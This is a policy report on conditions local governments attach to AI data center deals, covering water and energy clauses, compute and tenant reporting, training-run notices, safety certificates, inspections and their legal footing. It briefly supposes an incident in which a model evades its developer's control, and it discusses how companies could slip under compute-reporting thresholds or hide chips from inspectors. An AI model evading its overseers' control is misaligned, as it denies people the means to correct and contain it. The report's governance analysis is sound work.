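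But the Lancaster clause has no meter, report or fixed penalty behind it. The owners' annual report to the city council covers only clean energy. The limit leaves out water from wells or trucks, and a tenant's lawyer could argue that "their" use means the owners' use. If the city discovers a breach, the owners get 30 to 60 days to fix it before the city can ask a court for an order. A stronger version might read:

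> From the day its first building opens, each campus shall use no more than 20,000 gallons of water on any day. The limit covers every source of water and every owner, tenant and contractor. It excludes firefighting and one initial filling of the cooling system, whose volume the owner shall report to the city 30 days in advance. Before opening, the owner shall install a sealed meter on every supply, which city staff may read and test on one day's notice. By the tenth of each month, the owner shall send the city the previous month's daily readings, and the city shall publish them. The owner shall pay the city 5 cents for each gallon above the limit, within 30 days. This rate rises each year with consumer prices. After 30 days of excess use in a calendar year, the city may also restrict the supply to the limit. The owner shall keep a $2 million letter of credit in the city's favor and restore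 it within 30 days of any draw. An owner that sells a campus remains liable until the buyer has signed this agreement and supplied its own letter of credit.

The penalty has to cost the company more than it saves by breaking the limit. Suppose the example campus had this clause and switched to evaporative cooling, which uses more water but less power. If it used a million gallons a day and cut its power bill by 5%, it would save about $13 million a year and owe the city $17.9 million. Under a flat fine of $1,000 a day, it would owe only $365,000 a year, so the company would pay the fine and keep exceeding the limit.

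The city also has to be able to justify the rate, since American courts generally refuse to enforce fixed damages far above any plausible loss. As one benchmark, the developer in the Middlesex deal agreed to pay $14.1 million for access to the water and sewer systems, or about $35 for each gallon of daily use. At 5 cents a gallon, a campus that exceeds its limit by one gallon every day would pay about $18 a year. A city should record how it chose its rate, ideally by basing it on the cost of its next source of water.

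Lancaster's draft requires all electricity to come from clean sources, but it counts renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the country. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) points out that another city could exclude such certificates and require in-state supply. The larger problem is that the draft treats the clean-energy promise as kept for the whole twenty-year agreement if the owner shows before opening that ten-year contracts exist. The council would learn of a lapse in year 11 from the April reports, but the city could do nothing about it.

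An owner with contracts for only 80% clean power makes a single payment of $2.5 million per building on the eastern campus or $5 million on the western one. For the example campus, the $5 million payment would come to about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour of the shortfall over twenty years. A yearly payment for each kilowatt-hour of shortfall, based on metered use, would keep the penalty in proportion to the breach.

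### Conditions that states set

Some states have begun to attach similar conditions to their own tax breaks. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, announced an executive order under which data centers must provide information on energy affordability, community engagement, workforce and environmental protection to be eligible for certain state tax incentives, according to the Federation. Kentucky's incentive program requires an independent impact analysis, information on the effect on other electricity customers, a decommissioning plan and notice to the community before a project gets final approval.

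These conditions apply only to companies that want the incentive. Lancaster's developers took no city tax break, and Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) mentions one firm that has said it will not ask local communities for lower property tax rates. A state that relies on incentives to get information will therefore learn less about companies that can easily do without its money.

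Texas has tried to make data centers disclose information, first with a legal duty and then with a threat to deny their proposals. Since 2020, the state's water development board has asked data centers that use at least 10 million gallons a year for monthly figures, which the law requires them to provide. Goldenstein and Foxhall (2026) reported in *While data centers boom in Texas, their plans stay shrouded in secrecy* that fewer than a fifth of the 341 data centers did so in 2025. A separate voluntary survey by the Public Utility Commission also got few replies. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott called for a halt to new grid connections for data centers until state regulators and the grid operator could audit them. He said regulators should deny proposals that lack details of the company's tax breaks, power use and generation, water use and cooling, ownership, and efforts to reduce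 local impacts.

Abbott's demand should get more answers than a survey, because a company can ignore a survey but can't run a campus of this size without power unless it generates its own. The demand may not help residents much, because the governor's office did not tell reporters whether the public would see the information, and the grid operator treats data on individual projects as private. Tanner Crutcher, who heads the Delta County government, objects that counties now feel they must offer tax abatements to learn basic facts about a project. He wants the legislature to require disclosure without an incentive.

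The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, renewable power and reuse of waste heat every year, whether or not they receive a subsidy. The example campus has 800 times that much equipment. However, the European Commission's 2024 rules for the reporting database make only combined figures public and keep those for individual sites confidential. A town therefore can't use the public data to check whether a particular data center has kept its promises, though a regulator can use it to plan the grid.

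Texas's reporting threshold of ten million gallons a year is about 27,400 gallons a day, so a campus that kept to Lancaster's limit would not have to report at all. A local contract can fill gaps like this by requiring daily figures from one site and making them public. According to the Federation's review, bills in at least ten states address matters such as separate utility rates, environmental review and mandatory water or energy reporting. Their reach varies, so a local government shouldn't sign a contract assuming that a state law will supply the data later.

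### Whether to rely on community benefits agreements

Supporters of community benefits agreements argue that a contract can include commitments specific to one project, such as a water limit or a fund, that a zoning code can't. They add that a community's support is valuable now because companies are in a hurry to get sites and power and opposition can delay them, while legislation could take years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* makes this case and recommends that developers pay for the community's lawyers and technical experts. That would help small towns, which Columbia Law School says may not be able to afford to enforce an agreement against a very large company.

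AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* is much more skeptical. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that each agreement protects people from only one project. It also warns that a few negotiators can trade away a whole community's opposition without its consent, which weakens organizing. It strongly recommends legislation instead. Greg LeRoy directs Good Jobs First, which helped publish the first manual on these agreements 25 years ago. He fears that developers will use them to make bad deals look good. In *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* (2026), he argues that states should first repeal their sales-tax exemptions, put data centers in a separate rate class, and require 90 days' notice that names the end user.

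Local officials told the Federation that an agreement should supplement an ordinance and can't fix a gap in zoning. But four of the ten contracts limit the local rules that can apply to the project later, which makes the first objection more serious. Lancaster exempted its project from the data center zoning rules it was about to adopt. DeKalb's developers can ignore later ordinances unless they choose to accept them. Frederick County froze its zoning during construction in exchange for more than $110 million. El Paso can apply new measures to its Meta campus only if they are necessary for health and safety and apply citywide. The city is now writing a data center policy, and much of it may not apply to the Meta campus, the largest data center in its plans.

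Lancaster may have given up little in its concession. Its zoning officer had already advised that the city's code allowed the project, and demolition had begun months before the draft agreement, so the owners could have claimed a right to build under the old rules anyway. According to the Federation's paper, the city got no firm hiring numbers because work on the agreement started late. The process also supports AI Now's second objection. Lancaster Stands Up, a community group, reported that it first received a version of the agreement two days before the council voted. Residents can't enforce the agreement, because the draft gives rights only to the city and the owners. If a future council lost interest, no one else could hold the owners to the water limit.

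A government that can pass an ordinance should usually do that first and use the agreement for what an ordinance can't require, chiefly money and security. If a developer insists on protection from later rules, the agreement can limit that protection to building height, setbacks and permitted uses for a fixed number of years, and should state that later rules on safety, reporting and utilities still apply. The agreement can also give a residents' board the right to see the data and go to court. The Federation recommends this, and it would be a small burden on a company that keeps its promises.

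## Drafting a condition on compute reporting or AI safety

The Federation of American Scientists compared ten agreements, and its list of the topics they cover includes taxes, water, noise and outdoor lighting, but not computing capacity or AI safety. No other published deal between a developer and a US city, county or state seems to contain a term on either subject, though an unpublished one may, since most of these agreements are hard to find. Anyone drafting such a condition will probably have no local example to copy, so a sensible starting point is what a host government can observe.

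### Why the building is a useful place to look

Training the most capable AI models takes a very large amount of compute, meaning computing capacity or the number of calculations performed with it. A company can copy a finished model in hours, but it can't easily hide tens of thousands of chips, because they need buildings, a substation, cooling equipment and operators, and a public office has to approve much of this.

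Outsiders can already estimate a site's computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers do this using satellite images of cooling equipment and air-quality permits, which list backup generators. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted the cooling towers and fans and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, six sources gave figures of 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

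These methods measure the site but not what happens on it, and they often don't reveal which company is using the chips. Faivre and Cen point out that utilities already measure a site's electricity and water, but that separating AI use from other use is much harder. A local clause is most useful for obtaining facts that cameras and meters can't supply.

### How much training the example campus could do

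California's law on the most capable AI models applies to those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so this is a reasonable threshold to test the example campus against. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

Epoch AI's formula estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing the electrical power available for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the processors, memory and network equipment around it. For the NVL72 racks described earlier, the formula multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74. If each GPU draws 1.2 kilowatts, the total is about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, and the campus's 400 MW would run about 192,000 GPUs in 2,660 racks. At an assumed 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second each, the GPUs could together perform 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP per second and would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 hours.

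Real training runs are slower, because chips wait for data from one another and some break down. Idle time and maintenance also hold data centers' average power draw to 60% to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI. The last column of the table assumes that training runs at one-third of top speed, which is a guess. With NVL72 racks, the run would take 2.4 days at half of top speed and 6 days at one-fifth.

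The result also depends on the age of the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* measures one campus in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match its speed. It estimates 199,000 on 237 MW in September 2026 and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, as Google installs newer chips. The table scales both figures to 400 MW.

| Chips on the example campus | H100-equivalents | FLOP per second | Days to 10^26 at top speed | Days at one-third of top speed |
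|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha's mix in 2026 | 336,000 | 6.6 × 10^20 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Nvidia NVL72 racks | 484,000 | 9.6 × 10^20 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Google Omaha's projected mix in 2028 | 915,000 | 1.8 × 10^21 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The worldwide total provides a rough check on the table. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that those chips need more than 10 gigawatts. At that average, 400 MW would power at most 600,000 H100-equivalents, which is within the table's range.

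All three rows assume that the whole campus works on one model. A tenant with a tenth of the NVL72 racks would need 36 days. The whole campus could complete about 100 runs of this size in a year, so a monthly report could arrive weeks after a run had finished. A clause can exempt tenants with fewer than about 1,900 of these GPUs, which need 4 MW, because they couldn't reach 10^26 FLOP within a year.

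### What the law already requires of AI developers

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI models, the most capable ones. The European Union regulates these models through its AI Act, and a US federal order covered them until January 2025.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
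| New York's RAISE Act | Model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish and follow a safety framework; file disclosures; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | These duties began in August 2025 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | Model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or cluster faster than 10^20 FLOP per second | Report training runs; report the location and computing power of large clusters | Revoked January 2025 |

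New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. Most of the changes brought it closer to California's SB 53, but it goes further on incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In both states, only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which the New York law calls "large frontier developers", must publish a framework.

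The revoked federal order came closest to regulating data centers themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the order's cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second combined with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 42 MW of NVL72 racks would reach that computing speed, and the example campus would reach almost ten times that speed.

The three rules that survive apply to the developer of a model and don't require a landlord to disclose who is using a building. They also depend on the developer's own figures, since no government has an independent technical way to check how much compute a training run used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A local clause could add a second source of information, tied to a site that officials can visit. But one county would have information about only one site, so its reports would be much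 more useful if it sent them to a state office that could combine them with reports from other counties. New York would be a natural place to try this because it will have such an office. Governor Kathy Hochul also ordered a statewide moratorium on data center permits in July 2026, which gives the state time to decide what to ask of applicants.

### Reporting capacity and tenants

The mildest clause restores, for one site, part of what the federal order required:

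> By January 31 each year, and within 30 days of any change, the owner shall report to the county the megawatts of computing equipment on the site, the number of AI chips of each model, and the name and parent company of every business that uses more than 4 MW of that equipment, including customers of a cloud provider. The owner shall include the same duty in every lease.

The information may be split among several companies, so the reporting requirement has to cover all of them. The landlord knows the megawatts and the name on the lease, the server owner knows how many chips it has, and a cloud operator knows its customers. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the data center Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, so a report that named only the owner would omit the AI developer using it. Because tenants don't sign the contract, the clause's last sentence extends the reporting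 duty to them.

The county can check some of the report by comparing the reported megawatts with the generator permits and, if the contract allows the utility to share it, with the site's peak demand. Where servers are taxable, the owner also has to list their cost in a tax return. For the example campus that would be $15 billion, although state confidentiality law may limit who can see the return. These checks would probably catch an owner that reported half its real capacity, but not one that left out a tenth.

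The names of tenants and customers are harder to verify. A tenant can sign through an unfamiliar affiliate, and a cloud operator can move customers between sites in an afternoon, well before a 30-day notice is due. The operator may also object that its customer list is a trade secret. A county could reasonably publish the megawatts and chip counts and let the company ask to delay publication of the names. If the county agreed to keep the names secret permanently, residents would learn little beyond what Epoch AI can already estimate from satellite images.

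### Reporting large training runs

A stronger clause asks about the work itself:

> Any company that uses the site for part of a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP, wherever the rest takes place, shall notify the county within 30 days after the run passes that total and state how much of the run took place on the site.

Only the AI developer is sure to know what the chips were used for. A cloud operator knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but may not know whether the customer was training a model or answering users' questions. A landlord knows little more than how much power the tenant used.

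Using the arithmetic above, the county could work out whether a run was possible, but not whether it happened. For international treaties, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends first excluding computers that couldn't support a large training run, then verifying that the remaining ones are not doing one. A county could take the first step with only the capacity report, but the second requires technical access that no county has.

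A developer can also split a run between sites. If it performed 6 × 10^25 FLOP at the example campus and the same amount in another state, neither host would see a run above the threshold. The clause covers this case by counting the whole run, but the county would have to trust the developer's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies two other ways to stay under a threshold. A company can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further, or use distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one.

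The threshold will also become outdated. According to the same paper, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace it would grow sixteenfold in two years, and a threshold that only a few exceptional models meet today would soon cover routine work. A contract that lasts fifteen or twenty years should therefore use whatever threshold state law sets at the time, or let either side reopen the number every two years.

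### Certifying a safety framework

Counties already ask companies to certify things they can't easily check. Cedar Rapids requires a yearly certificate of the number of employees and their wages, and Pima County requires one about renewable energy. A clause on AI safety could use the same form:

> Every company that trains a model on the site using more than 10^26 FLOP shall certify each year that it has published a safety framework and followed it. The company shall also notify the county when it files an incident report on that model with a state or federal agency.

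A county official could check the AI developer's website to confirm that the framework exists, but could not judge whether the company had followed it without access to internal tests and people able to interpret them. The developer also writes the framework and can revise it, so it could weaken a commitment and still truthfully certify that it complies.

A safety condition adds little for the largest developers beyond what California and New York require. It would do more in other states and for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, which could train a model above the state laws' compute threshold on rented chips without having to publish a safety framework. If the contract lets the county withhold or recover money, a company that breaches the condition could also lose its tax break, a penalty that the state safety laws don't include.

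The full incident notice should go to state regulators, because a county is poorly placed to respond to a report that someone has stolen a model or that a model has evaded its developer's control. The county should learn that an incident occurred and whether it involved the local site. Its emergency managers may need more detail if the incident threatens people nearby.

A new tenant hasn't promised anything unless its lease repeats the duty. The clause could also miss a model that a company trained elsewhere and only runs at the site. Adding "or operates" would fix this, but a cloud provider may run models for thousands of customers and would resist certifying their conduct.

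### Allowing outside inspection

An inspection clause is the strongest of the four, because it doesn't rely entirely on the company's word:

> An independent inspector, selected by the state and paid by the owner, may inspect the site twice a year on five days' notice. The inspector may enter every room, count the AI chips, compare their serial numbers with purchase records, and examine records of the largest computing jobs. The inspector shall report to the county whether the owner's reports are accurate and shall keep all other information confidential.

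St. Louis offers a small precedent for outside checking. It requires an annual noise report from a third party, so the city doesn't have to rely on the company's measurements or hire its own acoustic engineers. El Paso's escorted visits would be of little use for counting chips.

Physical inspections can verify what equipment a data center contains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses inspecting sites for undeclared clusters, including checking for hidden rooms. It also discusses suppliers' records and security cameras, which are already standard in data centers. A county building inspector could help look for hidden rooms by comparing the finished building with the approved plans. An inspector with purchase records could also find out whether a company had removed chips since the last visit.

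Verifying what the chips have been calculating is much harder. The landlord may have no access to its tenants' servers, and the cloud operator's records show which customer ran a job but not necessarily why. The developer could explain a job, but the inspector would need the developer's software and training logs to check the explanation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that inspections become less effective when developers spread training over many smaller clusters. It suggests that whistleblower programs and records that track each chip from owner to owner could still work in that case. A single county can't run a national chip registry, but its contract can include protection for workers who report a breach.

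Companies would have good reason to object to an inspection clause. A frontier developer's data center may hold models worth billions of dollars, and each additional person with access adds a risk of theft. Inspectors can count chips without access to the models, so the contract could limit them to checking equipment, purchase records and job sizes. Inspections would then mainly verify the capacity report, and would give only partial evidence about training runs and almost none about safety practices.

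The choice between these clauses depends on what the county can use. The capacity and tenant report is worth asking for almost everywhere, because the company already has the information and the county can check much of it. The training-run notice is useful if a state agency will receive it. A safety certificate is easy to request but also easy to sign, so it may offer little assurance. An inspection clause would be mostly symbolic in a town without the budget or expertise to use it.

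### Public deals with compute or security terms

Brazil has attached a condition on compute to a data center tax break. In September 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed Law 15.504, which created Redata, a scheme that suspends several federal taxes on data center equipment. *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*, a notice from the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, lists the terms. A company must direct at least 10% of the computing capacity it installs with the tax break to the domestic market, scientific institutions or the government. It can instead spend an extra 10% of the value of its tax-free purchases on research and development. Every participant must also invest 2% of the value of those purchases in the country and meet all its electricity demand from renewable or low-emission sources.

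If the example campus joined, it would have to supply the domestic market with the output of about 40 MW, or 19,000 GPUs. Alternatively, it could spend 10% of the $15 billion price of its first set of servers, or $1.5 billion, on research and development, on top of the required 2%, or $300 million. The law provides for penalties for violations, according to Senado Notícias' *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada* (2026). Redata shows that a government can bargain for compute as well as money, though a company with many Brazilian customers might meet the 10% rule through ordinary sales. Redata governs who gets the computing service, and its published conditions don't mention how companies train or test their models. But a regulator can't enforce a 10% share without knowing the total, so the scheme needs some form of capacity reporting.

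US federal agencies have put more weight on security. In 2025 the Department of Energy offered to lease about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for AI data centers and power plants. Its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) aims, among other things, to find ways to support the computing needs of Oak Ridge National Laboratory from as early as October 2028. The request has sections that prohibit "entities of concern", require disclosure of foreign connections and provide for a security review of applicants, but no section on AI safety. Sweetspot, a site that summarizes government contracts, says that the foreign-ownership restrictions also apply to tenants. That makes Oak Ridge a useful precedent for a clause on tenants, because a public landlord has to know who the tenants are to apply such a rule. The city of Oak Ridge couldn't impose its own version through zoning, because local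 zoning doesn't apply to federal land there.

Applicants had until December 1, 2025, to respond to the Oak Ridge offer, and similar projects have since advanced elsewhere. At the US Department of Energy's site in Paducah, Kentucky, the investment company Brookfield will develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus as part of a project worth more than $100 billion. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the project will bring 600 permanent jobs and more generation and storage capacity than the campus needs. The announcement includes no term on compute or AI safety, though the lease could. When the department announced the project in July, the state utility commission still had to approve the power agreement. Construction should finish in 2031.

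Also in July 2026, the department's nuclear security agency chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for an AI data center at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, with 2 gigawatts of on-site power generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). In November the Army offered land at nine bases. Developers there must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen's *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (2026). Because these agencies own the land and can refuse to sign, they could make reporting tenants and large training runs a condition of any lease they are still negotiating.

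## Checking whether such a condition is lawful

A county usually owns nothing on the site, unlike a federal agency that leases out its own land, so its attorney has to find a legal basis for each of the four clauses: the capacity and tenant report, the notice of large training runs, the yearly safety certificate and the outside inspection. No court seems to have ruled on such a clause, so the attorney has to reason from older cases about beach houses, union agreements and cigarette ingredients. Much depends on whether the clause is part of a permit or a contract.

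### Whether the county has the power

Local governments have only the powers that their state gives them, and states follow two traditions. Under Dillon's Rule, a county can do only what a statute grants or clearly implies, and courts resolve doubts against the county. Virginia applies this rule strictly. Under home rule, a city can govern its own affairs unless state law forbids it. Many states mix the two. Illinois gives home rule automatically to cities with more than 25,000 people, including DeKalb. Texas cities with more than 5,000 people can adopt home-rule charters, as El Paso has, but Texas counties have only the powers that the state constitution and statutes grant.

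A home-rule city can usually add a reporting duty to its own contracts, but a county without home rule has to find the authority in the incentive statute. Texas's abatement law is fairly helpful because it requires each agreement to include inspection rights, a yearly certificate of compliance, a way to recapture lost tax, and every term that the owner agrees to. A county attorney could argue that the last item covers a compute report, and the company's lawyer could answer that the legislature had building projects in mind. The capacity report is the easiest to defend, because the number and price of the servers determine how much tax the county forgives. A county cannot add a reporting duty to a state sales-tax exemption, because the legislature sets the conditions.

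Columbia Law School notes that some states, including Texas, also limit by statute how and when governments can use community benefits agreements, and that a local group may be able to sign one where the government can't. A private group also avoids most of the constitutional limits described below, which bind only governments, but those limits would apply again if a city forced the company to sign with the group. The group also has no tax break to offer, only its support for the project.

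Even a home-rule city must yield to a conflicting state law, and some states have already restricted local rules on AI. California's SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since January 1, 2025, that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Texas's 2025 AI law overrides local ordinances, resolutions and rules on the use of AI systems. A California city that required a safety certificate by ordinance would almost certainly lose in court. The same requirement in a negotiated contract has a better chance because a contract is not obviously a "law", although the company could argue that the council's vote to approve it makes it one. SB 53 probably doesn't affect the capacity report, since a report of megawatts and chip counts doesn't cover how a developer manages risk.

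### Zoning conditions and contract terms

Four Supreme Court cases limit what a government can demand in return for a permit. In Nollan v. California Coastal Commission (1987), a state agency would let a family build a larger beach house only if the public could walk across their beach. The agency worried that the house would block the view of the ocean, which a path along the sand would not prevent. The Court required an "essential nexus", meaning the condition must address a harm the project causes. Dolan v. City of Tigard (1994) added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the harm, after an Oregon city told a store owner to give up land for a greenway and bicycle path.

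In Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District (2013), the Court applied both tests to demands for money, and to cases where the government refuses a permit because the owner rejects its terms. Sheetz v. County of El Dorado (2024) concerned a $23,420 traffic fee for a single manufactured home. The county had set the fee by legislation, and the Court held that legislated fees are not exempt from the tests, so a county can't avoid them by writing a condition into its zoning code.

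These tests clearly cover demands for land and money, but it is arguable whether they cover a duty to report. The county would argue that a reporting duty takes neither, so a court should ask only whether the rule reasonably serves public health, safety or welfare. The company would answer that trade secrets are property too, as the Supreme Court accepted in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). The inspection clause is more open to challenge because it makes the owner pay for the inspector, which a court might treat as a demand for money.

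Under either standard, a zoning condition needs some connection to the use of the land. The megawatt figure has a strong connection because a campus's electrical load determines how many generators it needs and how much heat and noise it gives off. Columbia Law School criticizes Lancaster's agreement for leaving out the expected megawatts, which makes it hard to judge the need for backup generators. Chip counts have a weaker connection to land use. The tenants' names are a problem because many state courts hold that zoning governs how people use land, not who uses it.

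Training-run notices and safety certificates have almost no connection to the land. A data center's generators make the same noise whether its chips are training a frontier model or serving videos. A county could argue that a stolen or uncontrolled model threatens public safety, but zoning exists largely to protect neighbors, and the harm would not fall mainly on them.

A county has more room to set conditions in a voluntary contract. In Leroy Land Development v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to apply Nollan to terms that a developer had accepted in a settlement. A company offered an incentive deal can likewise refuse it, pay the ordinary tax and build under the ordinary rules.

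This argument fails if the contract isn't really optional. If planners won't schedule the rezoning vote until the developer signs a benefits agreement, the company can argue that the agreement was in effect a permit condition. Columbia Law School warns that a city signing one must avoid terms that could support a claim that it took property without compensation. The safest course is to offer the tax break in exchange for the reporting clause and decide the zoning separately, on evidence about the land.

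### Partner or regulator

Federal law overrides conflicting state and local regulation. But when a government buys something or manages its own property, courts treat it more like a private business, which can set its own terms. The main cases involve the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law on unions, which leaves states very little room to regulate.

Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken the Act. The Supreme Court struck down this policy in Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould (1986) because the state was using its purchases to punish lawbreakers, not to get better goods. In the Boston Harbor case (1993), the Court allowed a Massachusetts water authority, which was under a court order to clean up the harbor, to require its contractors to accept a labor agreement with the unions. The Court reasoned that the authority wanted to finish one project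 on time, as a private developer would.

Chamber of Commerce v. Brown (2008) concerned a California law that barred employers from using state grants to encourage or discourage union organizing. The state argued that it was only controlling how its own money was spent. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the law's purpose was to set labor policy and its accounting rules and penalties pressured employers to stay silent. A regulation therefore doesn't count as a business decision just because a government attaches it to public money.

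Tax breaks are hard to classify as investment or regulation because the government gives up revenue but doesn't buy anything. Two decisions by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, reached different results. In Hotel Employees Local 57 v. Sage Hospitality Resources (2004), Pittsburgh helped finance a hotel and required a labor agreement for it. The court treated the city as an investor because a strike could have threatened the revenue that would repay the financing. In Associated Builders and Contractors v. City of Jersey City (2016), the city required labor agreements on private projects that received tax abatements. The court treated the city as a regulator because it had no money of its own at stake.

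The Jersey City case is the closest precedent for a county that adds an AI clause to an ordinary abatement, and it favors the company. The county would have a stronger argument if it leased out the land or lent money. Under Missouri's Chapter 100, the city holds title to the equipment and is formally the landlord. But a court might give that title little weight, because the company's lease payments repay the bonds.

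A county can strengthen its position by tying each clause to its own finances. Chip counts and purchase dates help it forecast server tax revenue, and a tenant list helps it see how much revenue depends on one business. An inspection can verify this information. The county has no comparable financial reason to ask whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so that clause looks most like the policies in Gould and Brown.

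The number of deals also matters. The Court accepted the Boston Harbor agreement partly because it covered a single project. If every county in a state asked for the same report, the demand would look more like regulation.

### The federal position on state AI laws

The distinction between partner and regulator matters only if a federal law would otherwise displace the clause. Congress has so far passed no statute that displaces state AI laws in general. The strongest federal action is an executive order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11, 2026, according to Axios's *Justice Department joins xAI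 challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and had to include laws that compel AI companies to report information in ways that violate the Constitution.

The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. Such a standard could affect the training-run notice and the safety certificate, but the commission would need authority from Congress to adopt it, and critics could argue that communications law doesn't cover training a model. An executive order can't displace state law without support from a statute or the Constitution.

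The order told the president's advisers to draft a national AI law but not to propose displacing otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", except through general permitting reforms. A county could cite this exemption as evidence that the administration accepts local control of data centers, and the wording may also cover a compute report. However, the exemption applies only to the advisers' proposal, so it doesn't bind Congress or stop the task force from suing. It would help a safety certificate less, because a certificate concerns models more than infrastructure.

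*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that six months after the order, states were increasingly passing AI laws while Congress had stalled. In its most prominent challenge, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, which makes the Grok models, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The department's complaint rests on the Equal Protection Clause, which forbids governments from discriminating without justification, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). That argument does not obviously apply to a count of chips. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considers blocking it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

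Legislation pending in Congress is a greater threat to the clauses. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would bar states and local governments for three years from having laws aimed specifically at how companies develop AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill in the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo yearly audits and report serious incidents to a new federal official. In exchange, no state or "political subdivision", which includes counties and cities, could impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports.

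The bill would leave some of the four clauses intact and displace others. Megawatts and chip counts are facts about a building, and the bill restricts only duties on companies that build, train or own AI models, so a landlord that does none of these could still have to report them. Meta might be both landlord and developer, but its chip counts would probably still fall outside the subjects the bill restricts. The safety certificate and the incident notice clearly fall within those subjects, and the training-run notice probably does too if the county wants it for safety reasons. An inspector could still count chips, but reviewing job records to judge catastrophic risk would amount to an outside audit.

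The bill makes exceptions for generally applicable laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for minors, and state governments' own purchases and use of AI. None mentions data centers. The purchasing exception covers only state governments, so a county could not rely on it by claiming to act as a buyer.

Lawyers would also argue about whether a signed contract is a "requirement" that a county "imposes". In Cipollone v. Liggett Group (1992), four justices reasoned that a company's own express promise was not a requirement imposed by the state. But in American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles (2013), the Court struck down parking and placard rules that the city's port had put into contracts with trucking companies, because the port could enforce them with criminal penalties. A clause enforceable only through ordinary contract remedies would be closer to Cipollone, but a court could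 still find that a county imposed it if every applicant had to accept it.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the laws the sponsors have in mind: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. This suggests that they weren't thinking of county contracts, although courts usually give more weight to a statute's words than to its sponsors' aims. The summary also says state attorneys general could opt in to receive federal audit and incident reports. A county could ask its state's attorney general to share what the law allows, which might substitute for local reports.

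Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), that a single national standard would give developers clear rules and avoid a patchwork of state ones. Critics of the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, object that it would turn the minimum protections that states can now exceed into a national maximum. The bill's supporters are right that a national regulator could judge a safety framework better than a county could. Their argument is much weaker against a requirement to report megawatts and tenants, which doesn't regulate how anyone develops a model.

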